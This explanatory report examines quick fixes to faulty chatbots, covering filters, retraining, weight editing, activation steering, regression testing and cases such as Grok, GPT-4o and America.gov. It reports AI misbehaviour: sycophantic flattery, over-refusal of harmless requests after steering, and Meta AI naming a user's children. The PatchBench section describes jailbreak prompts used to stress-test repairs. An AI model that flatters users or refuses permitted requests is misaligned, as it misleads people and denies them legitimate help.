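Some experts think prompts and filters are not enough to fix serious faults. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told the Associated Press that fixing the problem would probably require retraining. With a new version due that night, she said, all xAI could do was apply "some more Band-Aids, like adding filters on responses and tweaking the prompt". She said changing the instructions might make Grok "a little bit better".

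Ringer was speaking before xAI blamed retired instructions that had been restored by accident. If that account is right, deleting them was the right fix for much of what happened on 8 July, and retraining would have been a slow way to address a problem that training hadn't caused. But she may have been right about the rest. Musk soon complained that he couldn't fix Grok's problems by changing the system prompt because of what the model had learned in training.

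Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, has the stronger case. He told Goldman that targeted interventions might reduce sycophancy slightly, but that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A filter can detect a word like "honey", but sycophancy isn't limited to particular words or topics. To detect flattery about a business plan, a filter would have to assess whether the plan was any good. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o's sycophancy came from its reward signals, so that was the place to correct it.

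Retraining can also introduce new faults, which counts against treating it as the safe option. It produced the flattering GPT-4o, and a training reward produced the goblins. In both cases, OpenAI meant to improve the model but did not foresee what else the reward would encourage. It also took OpenAI months to find the source of the goblins. A company that retrains a model before it understands a fault may leave the cause in place and add another fault.

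It usually makes sense to add a filter first and then retrain the model. Retraining might take two months, and the parents' chatbot shouldn't keep recommending honey in the meantime. A filter also lets a developer train a less cautious model. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that permissive models keep conversations useful but need stronger downstream moderation. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which hardly ever refused a harmless request, is an obvious candidate for such moderation.

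But two fixes can interfere with each other. Once the company has retrained the chatbot, 392 of the 400 dangerous answers become warnings that honey isn't safe for babies under 12 months. Those warnings contain the words the filter looks for. If it blocks 85% of them, as it did with the dangerous answers, about 333 parents who would have received correct advice get an apology instead. The filter also stops about seven of the eight remaining dangerous answers. Only 2% of its blocks are correct, because retraining has made dangerous answers rare.

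The filter was a good fix on the first evening, but it becomes a bad one once the model has been retrained. The company could replace it with a classifier that distinguishes recommending honey from warning against it, or log the old rule's matches for a week without blocking anything and then decide whether to delete it. Unless somebody remembers to do this, the rule may stay in place for years, as the block on gorillas in Google Photos did.

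## Editing weights and steering activations

Researchers have developed two ways to correct the model itself without spending weeks retraining it. Model editing changes a small, chosen part of the weights. Activation steering alters the values the model computes as it runs, without changing the weights. Both are still mainly research methods. Anthropic once listed steering among the safeguards of a released model but withdrew those safeguards within days. No major developer appears to have described using model editing to correct a live chatbot.

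### Finding and rewriting one fact

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's numbers separately. Someone editing a fact first has to find the layer where the model retrieves it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, are used to complete factual statements. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then reran the noisy version with the original numbers restored at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability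 came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers.

Their editing method, ROME, treats part of such a block, a matrix of weights W, as a lookup table. A key k, which represents the subject, goes in, and a value v, which carries facts about the subject, comes out, so that Wk = v. To write a new fact, the editor picks the subject's key kₙ, searches for a value vₙ that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

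W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₙ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₙ − Wkₙ) / ((C⁻¹kₙ)ᵀkₙ).

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the editor wants and the block's current output. C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change small for keys common there. Multiplying W′ by kₙ gives exactly vₙ.

A toy example without C shows how overlapping keys cause side effects. Let W be the single row (2, 1) and the subject's key (1, 0), so the output is 2. To change the output to 5, the editor adds (3, 0) to W, which makes W′ (5, 1). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) is still 1. But the output for a subject with the key (0.5, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, rises from 2 to 3.5.

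The method works very well when judged only on the edited fact. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after editing, up from 22.2% before.

### The facts that follow from a changed fact

Editing one fact in a model can imply changes to others, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, when Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, the league he played in and the country he lived in also changed, but his nationality didn't. The researchers tested ROME and two other editing methods, counting only edits that had succeeded and only related questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and method.

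When the edited models failed, they usually gave another wrong answer or text such as "unknown" rather than the old fact. In samples of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME, only 20% to 27% repeated the old fact. An edit can therefore replace a consistent set of outdated facts with an inconsistent mixture.

Edits about famous subjects were particularly difficult. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got 53.8% of the logical consequences right after ROME edits about randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% after edits about popular ones. Changing a fact about a well-known person or place requires changing more related facts. This is a problem for quick fixes because errors that attract press coverage are likely to concern somebody famous.

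Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before the question, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". This outperformed ROME by more than 10 percentage points on one model and 29 on another. The model could use the sentence while computing its answer, whereas ROME had changed only what the model retrieved about the subject.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran five editing methods on GPT-J and measured two rates for each edit:

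- Propagation = related facts correctly updated / related facts that should change
- Disturbance = correct facts made wrong / nearby facts that should stay the same

Propagation averaged 62.5% and disturbance 64.7%. At those rates, an edit that implied ten changes and had ten nearby facts to preserve would get about six of the changes right and spoil six or seven of the nearby facts. The method with the least disturbance spoiled 54.5%. Disturbance was higher where the facts to be preserved had similar keys, as one would expect from the toy example, although Huang and colleagues treat this only as a correlation. Their own method works out all the changes around an edit together and skips edits that look too risky. They report improvements of at least 7% on both kinds of measure.

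These rates come from a small, old model and apply to facts closely related to the edited one. Neither study shows that an edit about Messi would damage answers about chemistry.

Mitchell told Stanford HAI that edits also start to conflict with one another when developers put many of them into a model's weights. His group's alternative, SERAC, keeps corrections in a separate list and overrides the model when one applies. Ten thousand corrections stored this way are less likely to get mixed up than the same number of edits to the weights. When the list grows too long, a developer could train a new copy of the model to imitate the old model and the list together, then start an empty list. Mitchell said SERAC was still far from perfect at handling the consequences of a correction.

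### Repairing models that write outdated code

The strongest recent case for editing comes from programming. A code model learns the software libraries that existed when its developer trained it. If a later release removes a setting from a function, the model keeps using the setting, and the code it writes fails in every tool built on that model.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair such errors with a method called ASTRA, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The repair needs a description of the changed function and one correct program, and it has four steps:

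1. Give the model the task in four different wordings, together with the correct program, and find every token that the model doesn't clearly prefer to its strongest alternative.
2. Select the neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) that contribute most to those choices.
3. Solve one set of linear equations for a change to those neurons' weights that corrects all the failing tokens together.
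4. Run the model again and repeat the first and third steps, up to ten times.

When the researchers corrected the tokens one after another instead of solving for them all together, the share of working programs fell by 34.2 percentage points, because the corrections shared neurons and a later one could undo an earlier one.

Gu and colleagues tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks with three models. The test requests didn't mention the changed function's new form. The unrepaired models solved an average of 20.1% of the tasks. STAR, the best of the older methods, raised this to 48.4%. ASTRA raised it to 66.7% and took an average of 2.7 seconds per repair. A third of ASTRA's repairs still didn't produce a working program, possibly because some of those programs had other faults.

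To measure side effects, the researchers made 132 separate repairs for each model and method, using ordinary programming problems. They compared the model's output on 32 unrelated problems before and after each repair. The table shows the average change in BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference text. "Low-rank fine-tuning" trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B | MiniCPM5-1B |
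|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | −0.14% | −2.03% | −4.11% |
| STAR | +0.16% | −1.59% | −1.66% |
| AlphaEdit | −1.42% | −4.83% | −10.77% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | +0.09% | −2.37% | −0.15% |

ASTRA had little effect on unrelated code in the two larger models and a larger effect in the small one, where the same kind of repair alters a larger share of the neurons. In the larger models, the accuracy of individual tokens rose slightly.

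These results are encouraging, but they leave out some of what a developer would want to know. BLEU measures similarity of text, and the researchers didn't run the programs in this test, so a small fall in the score could mean several broken programs or none. The 32 problems were also unrelated to the repair, while regressions are most likely in requests close to it. For example, a programmer whose project still depends on the old version of the library might now get code for the new one. Each figure is also for a single repair, and a maintainer would want to make hundreds.

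Gu and colleagues compare such a repair to "a hotfix between two retrainings". A developer can store it as a small file of changed weights, review it and remove it later. The researchers still advise checking for regressions before accepting a repair.

### Adding a direction to the model's internal values

Activation steering changes the numbers that represent each token while the model is running. In its simplest form, the developer adds the same list of numbers, r, at a chosen layer:

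h′ = h + αr.

Here h is the original list, h′ is the steered list, and α sets the strength. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a common way to find r is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the second set's average internal values from the first's. If the values average (3, 1) when a model refuses and (1, 1) when it complies, then r is (2, 0), and adding it makes refusal more likely.

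Steering is appealing as a quick fix because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and little extra computing, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. It could also target faults that no list of words can describe. Anthropic's researchers found directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy" in two open models, according to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. Adding the sycophancy direction made a model flatter users excessively, so a developer might subtract it from a model that already does this.

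Steering that is always on affects every conversation. Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024, when it strengthened an internal feature connected with the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to the modified model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model advised a user with $10 to spend it on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

The effect also varies from one request to another. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which a direction that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. A developer who subtracts the sycophancy direction could therefore make some answers more flattering.

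Conditional steering tries to limit these effects by acting only on requests that look like the ones that failed:

h′ = h + α × g(h) × r.

The gate g(h) is 1 if the model's internal values for a request match a learned pattern closely enough and 0 otherwise. When the gate is 0, the model runs exactly as before.

### Steering in products

The clearest sign of steering in a commercial product is the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which limited help with developing advanced language models. In the document published with the model, which Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would work through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The quotation doesn't establish which of the three Anthropic used, or for how many requests, and the safeguard was a planned restriction rather than a correction to a public failure. thezvi reports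 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. The revised document, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model instead.

Other offers of steering have been more experimental. Anthropic invited developers to apply for a trial service that adjusts some of Claude's internal features, but warned that it was "not intended for production use". Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, promoted a steering platform in Ho (2024), *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, but a vendor's announcement is poor evidence that anyone relied on the platform. As examples of how staff deal with harmful outputs, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions changing the reward models used in training and adjusting system prompts.

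Companies do use models' activations in filters. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed probes, which read activations without changing them.

### What happens around a repaired failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely steering corrects a failure. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's safety training. They discarded unsuitable prompts and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. A classifier called WildGuard identified 6,380 unsafe answers that complied with the request. A language model ranked these by harmfulness, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model, for a total of 400 verified failures.

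For every failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring requests. Nineteen have the same harmful purpose in a different form, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a version with spelling mistakes. Of the ten harmless ones, five keep the structure of the original and five reuse its alarming words. If the original asked for five ways to break into a parked car, a harmless neighbour might ask for five ways to clean one, or how the police investigate break-ins.

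The two scores are simple percentages:

- Harmful-neighbour score = refusals of the original request and its 19 harmful variants / 20
- Harmless-neighbour score = harmless neighbours the model didn't refuse / 10

A perfect repair would score 100% on both. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on one model from each of four companies. AST adds a refusal direction to every request. CAST adds the same direction only when its gate opens. AdaSteer varies the strength with the request and adds a second direction to prevent unnecessary refusals. AlphaSteer computes a different addition for each request and is designed to make it almost zero for harmless ones. In the table, the harmful-neighbour score comes first in each cell.

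| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

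All four methods made the models refuse far more of the harmful requests, but also more of the harmless ones. AST was the least selective, and with it Gemma refused more than 70% of the neighbouring harmless requests.

The most important finding is that CAST caused damage that would not have shown up on a common test. The researchers also tested each model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The next table shows how CAST changed both results, in percentage points.

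| | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.07 | −0.52 | −1.16 | −3.44 |
| Harmless-neighbour score | −26.3 | −22.0 | −7.8 | −16.2 |

After the fix, Llama refused about three in ten harmless neighbouring requests, up from almost none. A developer who checked it only with MMLU would have missed this and concluded that the fix had no side effects. The drops in score for Llama and Gemma are too large to be chance, since each score covers 500 requests.

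The gate probably explains the contrast. Exam questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so the gate stays closed and the model answers as usual. A harmless neighbour shares words or structure with a jailbreak, so the gate often opens. The researchers had also trained the gate to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions, which is much easier than telling them from harmless neighbours. Llama's extra refusals under CAST came more from similar structure, and Gemma's more from similar words.

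A steering method can also score well on neighbours while lowering the model's MMLU score, so both tests are needed. With AdaSteer, Mistral still answered 96.0% of the harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by 11.85 points. AlphaSteer on Qwen had the best pair of neighbour scores in the experiment but lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 4.88 points.

### How far to trust the scores

The trade-off also appeared in a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights. AlphaSteer had the highest harmful-neighbour score (79.7%) and the lowest harmless-neighbour score (74.8%). CAST scored much lower on harmful neighbours (44.6%) and much higher on harmless ones (94.6%). But AST, which was very destructive in the small models, kept 94.5% of the harmless neighbours in this one. A developer therefore can't choose a method for one model based on its results on another.

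WildGuard classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals, so its mistakes affect every score. Three people checked 202 of its labels, and the majority agreed with 92.6% of them. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals they had identified and wrongly counted four other answers as refusals, so the models probably refused slightly more harmless requests than the scores show.

When Canesse and colleagues repeated the test with neighbours written by GPT-4o, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but CAST's results got worse. The fall in its harmless-neighbour score was 37.6 points on Llama and 33.2 on Gemma. The central result therefore doesn't depend on a single generator, though the exact percentages vary with the choice of neighbours.

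The harmless-neighbour score also counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one, so it can fail to reflect damage to the quality of answers. The experiment also only approximates a quick fix. The researchers fitted each method once per model, using hundreds of examples or more, and then tested it around all 50 failures. They also tuned it on separate requests that included harmless neighbours. A developer who responds to one failure overnight would have fewer examples and less time to tune, which could easily make the fix less precise. But a fix for one narrow failure might also harm fewer other answers.

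### What carries over to prompts and filters

The two scores depend only on requests and answers, so a developer can use them for any kind of fix. MMLU should also miss errors caused by other fixes, at least those that act only on certain requests. CAST's gate works much like a filter with a threshold. A new filter for questions about explosives would hardly change a general exam score even if it blocked every question about the history of mining, because few exam questions would trigger it.

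These percentages don't apply to filters or system prompts. Steering changes the answers themselves, whereas a filter leaves every answer it passes unchanged. AST lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points, and a filter could do that only by blocking a large share of the exam. A developer can write an exception into a system prompt, such as "questions about the law are fine", but not into a steering direction, although the gate could in principle learn the distinction from examples. Canesse and colleagues did not compare steering with prompts or filters, so we can't tell from their experiment which would do the least harm.

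Ripple effects have no close equivalent in filtering. A filter can block the name of a former prime minister but can't supply the new one. A system prompt can supply it, and the experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the model will handle the consequences better than after an edit. But their test put one new fact directly before one question. A developer who put thousands of corrections in the prompt would run into the limits on how many instructions a model can follow. Editing, or a separate list like SERAC, would be most useful in that case.

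Editing and steering also require access to the model's internals. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't change the model's weights or activations, so if its chatbot fails in public, it has to use a fix outside the model or wait for the developer to change the model.

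## How often quick fixes cause new errors, and how to test for them

Canesse and colleagues could report the side effects of steering as percentages because they recorded every repair, whether it went well or badly. Outsiders have no such record for commercial products. They know about the fixes that companies announce and the ones that users or journalists notice, and a fix gets far more attention when it goes wrong.

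### Why public cases can't give a rate

Suppose developers make 1,000 quick fixes in a year and 20 of them cause a serious new error. Journalists report 12 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980. Anyone who looks only at the 22 reported fixes will find that 55% caused a serious new error, although the true rate is 2%.

The correction depends on a number nobody knows. If a bad fix is k times as likely to be reported as a good one, then

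true odds of a bad fix = odds among reported fixes / k.

In the example, k is about 59. If it were 5, the same 22 reports would imply that about 19% of all fixes went wrong.

Some faulty fixes never become public, which creates a bias in the other direction. Users complained about Claude Code for weeks, but only wider tests showed that one line about length had lowered a score by 3%. Companies may also say little about a change when they make it. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had said too little.

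Databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies news reports about AI. OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026) classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that an AI system was involved and somebody suffered harm. To count the incidents that followed a fix, a researcher would also need to know what the company had changed beforehand. Even a complete count wouldn't give the error rate, because it would leave out the fixes that caused no incident.

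*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) is one programmer's fuller record, though not of a commercial chatbot. It covers 118 failures, most of them over six weeks, by AI agents editing a personal collection of documents and scripts. After the fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended too soon, so the share that recurred could be anywhere from 33% to 93%.

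Some of the fixes also caused new faults. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer to stop agents from working on outdated copies of files, but it kept updating the files while agents were using them, which sometimes led to conflicting versions. Another fix blocked dangerous commands, but it also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. The study gives these examples but doesn't count what share of the fixes did harm.

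### The record of conventional software

Researchers have better figures for ordinary software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, 39% were incorrect. The developers and reviewers of the incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough, and 27% of these fixes were made by developers who had never touched the files before.

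An incorrect fix may leave part of the old bug in place without causing a new error. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower estimate, covering new defects only, by Capers Jones, a writer on software quality. He estimated that roughly 7% of all repairs introduce new defects, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications.

These figures are for fixes in general. Developers might make more mistakes in hot fixes, the urgent kind that most resembles a quick fix to a chatbot. Hanna and colleagues searched a dataset of more than 61,000 code repositories for hot fixes and compared them with regular ones. Hot fixes were up to 24.68% less likely to include changes to test files. They had at most five reviewers, while regular fixes had up to 16. Yet maintainers accepted hot fixes up to 25% more often. Less testing and easier acceptance could well let more errors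 through, but the researchers didn't measure how many fixes failed.

The set of hot fixes was also small and uncertain. Three language models sorted the bug reports into urgent and not urgent, and the number of hot fixes ranged from 37 to 270 depending on the model. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only about half of the labels from the two less strict models.

The rates of bad fixes found in software studies don't transfer to chatbots. A fix to an operating system usually either handles a given input correctly or doesn't, whereas a new line in a system prompt changes the probabilities of answers in every conversation. It almost certainly makes a few answers worse, so the share of fixes counted as bad depends on how large a loss one is prepared to ignore. That would tend to make the rate higher for chatbots, but some chatbot fixes, such as adding a name to a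 blocklist or restoring last week's model, are much simpler than repairing a concurrency bug. Bad fixes may also be harder to detect in chatbots, because a faulty operating system often crashes, while a person who gets a slightly worse answer may never know. The software studies make it reasonable to expect that hurried fixes sometimes do harm, but they don't show whether that happens with 2% of chatbot fixes or 20%.

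### What outsiders could establish in September 2026

Two cases from September 2026 show how hard it is to judge even a single change from outside.

The US government launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, on 29 September. According to the AFP report *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), when the chatbot was asked on launch day about fraud in the 2020 election, it said that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. Asked the same question the next day, it replied that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

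Other reporters' results fit an overnight fix less well than these do. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that refusals began while President Trump was still speaking at the launch and extended to questions about whether he had been impeached or convicted. On 30 September, Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 a.m., while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again.

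The chatbot also responded inconsistently to questions about inflation. On 30 September it told AFP that official data did not support the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. It refused a similar question from CNN's Daniel Dale the same day, according to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*.

Lotz collected several possible explanations. David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel office, said such questions might be near the model's limit for political content, so that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently, or users might be receiving stored replies, since America.gov says it may reuse an answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the chatbot's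 restrictions might also be shaping its answers to suit the president or his party.

News outlets differed in how much they inferred about the cause. The headline on Weissert's report blamed the White House, and The New Republic wrote that someone at the agency that runs the site appeared to have altered the chatbot. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. Nobody had confirmed a cause by 1 October.

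The best evidence for a deliberate change is that refusals on different subjects used nearly the same sentence about not providing political commentary, which suggests an instruction or a stock reply. But the developers could have included it from the start, with borderline questions triggering it only sometimes. Stored replies also make refusals hard to count, because two people who receive the same refusal within two hours may be seeing a single model output.

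Repeating the question more times would have helped. Suppose a reporter had asked one question five times on Tuesday and five times on Wednesday, always more than two hours apart, and had received five answers and then five refusals. If nothing had changed, a split that clean would occur less than 1% of the time. The reporter still wouldn't know whether someone had edited the prompt, added a filter or sent the question to the other model.

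A user asked a chatbot how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and other services because of a new law. The chatbot first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day, it declined to estimate how legislation would change benefits. If someone made a quick fix between the two answers, it caused a regression, because the chatbot's site exists to help people with government services.

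Meta confirmed that it had made a fix but didn't explain it. Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, had posted a video of herself singing in a car with one of her daughters. Under the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that Robins tapped on the question and got an answer naming both of her daughters. Meta AI then suggested more questions, including one about their ages. Much of the information came from posts by relatives, such as the girls' grandparents.

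A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the feature should never have suggested such questions. Infobae's *Meta revisará las sugerencias de su IA* (2026) reports both that Meta would change the suggestions and that it had already solved the problem. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did Meta Change Its AI After Tracking Children's Data?* (2026) also reports that Meta has changed the system, but neither article explains how.

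Meta could have done this by telling the model that writes the suggestions to avoid the subject of children, by filtering the finished suggestions, or by no longer offering any under family videos. These fixes would fail in different ways. For example, a filter for the word "child" would miss "Who's the girl in the back seat?", while removing suggestions from all family videos would also remove harmless ones about the song.

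It is also unclear whether the fix affected the answers. Meta defended the answers by saying its AI uses only posts that the person asking can already see. If Meta changed only the suggestions, someone who typed the question might still get the girls' names. Outsiders could test this by setting up a few accounts for an invented family, checking which suggestions appear, and typing in the missing ones.

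### Testing a fix step by step

A developer has access that outsiders lack, so it can test a fix before relying on it. Suppose the supermarket from the earlier example wants to replace its crude block on "bleach" with a new line in the system prompt: "Never recommend mixing cleaning products." A thorough test has six steps.

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The developer sends the original question 50 times with the old prompt, the same context and the same settings, and gets the dangerous advice ten times. The failure rate is therefore about 20%. If the new line had no effect, 14 safe answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so 14 is the least that the developer should ask for.
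2. **Test neighbouring requests.** Some of these should be dangerous, such as questions about drains and lunchboxes. Others should only look dangerous, such as a request for a bread recipe with unbleached flour or a question about why bleach and vinegar are unsafe together. PatchBench showed that a general exam can miss the damage here.
3. **Test ordinary requests.** The developer takes a random sample of real conversations and compares the answers under the two prompts. If several models use the prompt, each needs its own test.
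4. **Run ablations.** The developer removes the new line and checks that the failure returns, then removes older lines on the same subject, alone and together with the new one. An old line such as "Always suggest a household remedy" might be causing the trouble.
5. **Release gradually.** The product uses the new prompt for a random 1% of conversations and the old one for the rest. Because both groups run at the same time, a holiday or a news story affects them equally.
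6. **Monitor the fix and set a date for removing it.** The developer tracks refusals, complaints and the length of answers, and records the reason for the line, the model it was written for and the day on which someone will test whether it is still needed.

The first step can be difficult. While Anthropic was looking for the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, two unrelated experiments made the search harder. One changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions built for the public.

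The gradual release needs measures that would reveal the likely harm. Users' ratings did not do so in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, and the supermarket's developer should not rely on customers' approval either, because a customer may be happy with dangerous advice.

When people could be poisoned that evening, the developer shouldn't wait for all six steps. Running the first step and testing a few dozen similar requests might take under an hour. The supermarket could then release the new prompt line to everyone and finish the other tests later, keeping the old prompt and its block on "bleach" ready to restore.

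### How many requests a test needs

Small regressions are expensive to detect. Suppose a coding assistant solves 70% of problems under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each version gets its own random set of problems, the number needed per version is

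n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The two constants come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. With rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the term in square brackets is 0.4311. Dividing it by 0.03² gives about 479, and multiplying that by about 7.85 gives roughly 3,760 problems per version, or 7,520 in all.

The required sample size depends most on the size of the difference, because the formula divides by the difference squared. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes only about 350 problems per version. Rare errors require much larger samples. To detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer needs about 23,500 harmless requests per version, even though the rate has doubled.

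A paired test gives both versions the same requests and ignores the ones on which their results agree. If w is the share of requests that went from good to bad and b the share that went from bad to good, the number of requests is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × (w + b) / (w − b)².

Suppose 5% of the problems went from solved to unsolved and 2% went the other way. The net fall is still three percentage points, but the developer now needs only about 610 problems, each given to both versions. Using the same problems removes the variation that comes from one version happening to get harder ones.

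| Change to detect | Requests per version, separate sets | Requests in a paired test | Assumption for the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 70% to 60% | 350 | 110 | 12% get worse, 2% get better |
| Success falls from 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 610 | 5% get worse, 2% get better |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 7,850 | The fix only adds refusals |

The paired test's advantage depends on how consistent the model is. If chance alone decided whether the model solved any given problem, the two versions would disagree on about 43% of the problems, and the paired test would need as many problems as the ordinary one. A developer can reduce the effect of chance by asking each question several times and comparing the averages. But asking 94 questions 40 times each, which produces 3,760 answers, still doesn't test subjects that the questions leave out.

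A developer who only wants to check whether a fix ever causes a serious fault can use a simpler rule. If a fault affects a share p of requests, testing about 3/p random requests gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means about 300 requests for a fault that affects 1% of requests and 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. Someone still has to recognise the fault, which is easy for a refusal and harder for subtly wrong advice.

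Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a harmless fix goes through 20 independent evaluations at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 64%. After a single bad result, it is sensible to repeat that evaluation with new questions before deciding whether to keep the fix.

A hurried developer will therefore usually miss small regressions. With a hundred requests, a team can catch a blocklist entry that ruins 5% of recipes, but an overnight test of a few hundred will often miss a three-point fall in coding ability. Gradual release provides the larger samples needed. If a product has ten million conversations a day, releasing a fix to 1% of them yields 100,000 conversations in a day. That is enough to compare overall refusal rates very precisely, though people or another model still have to judge which refusals were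 wrong.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all announced new controls after their failures.

| Company | Main promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model; continue ablations; release risky changes gradually | Very little, because the tests are internal |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Block a launch over faults in behaviour; offer some updates to volunteers first; publish known limitations | The trials for volunteers and the published limitations |
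| xAI, May and July 2025 | Publish Grok's prompts and review changes to them; add monitoring and checks before release | The published prompts, but not whether they are complete |

Each company mainly addressed its most recent failure. OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite the misgivings of some expert testers, so it promised to let such misgivings block future launches even when user trials look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit in May, so it promised to review edits.

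Anthropic went furthest in controlling individual lines of a prompt. It had written its length limits for Claude Opus 4.7, but they also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so it told its engineers to apply such changes only to the intended model. For anything that might make the model less capable, it promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a time before wider release. More time alone might not have helped, since the length limits had already passed several weeks of tests. The promise of broader evaluations is probably more valuable, but it covers only Claude Code.

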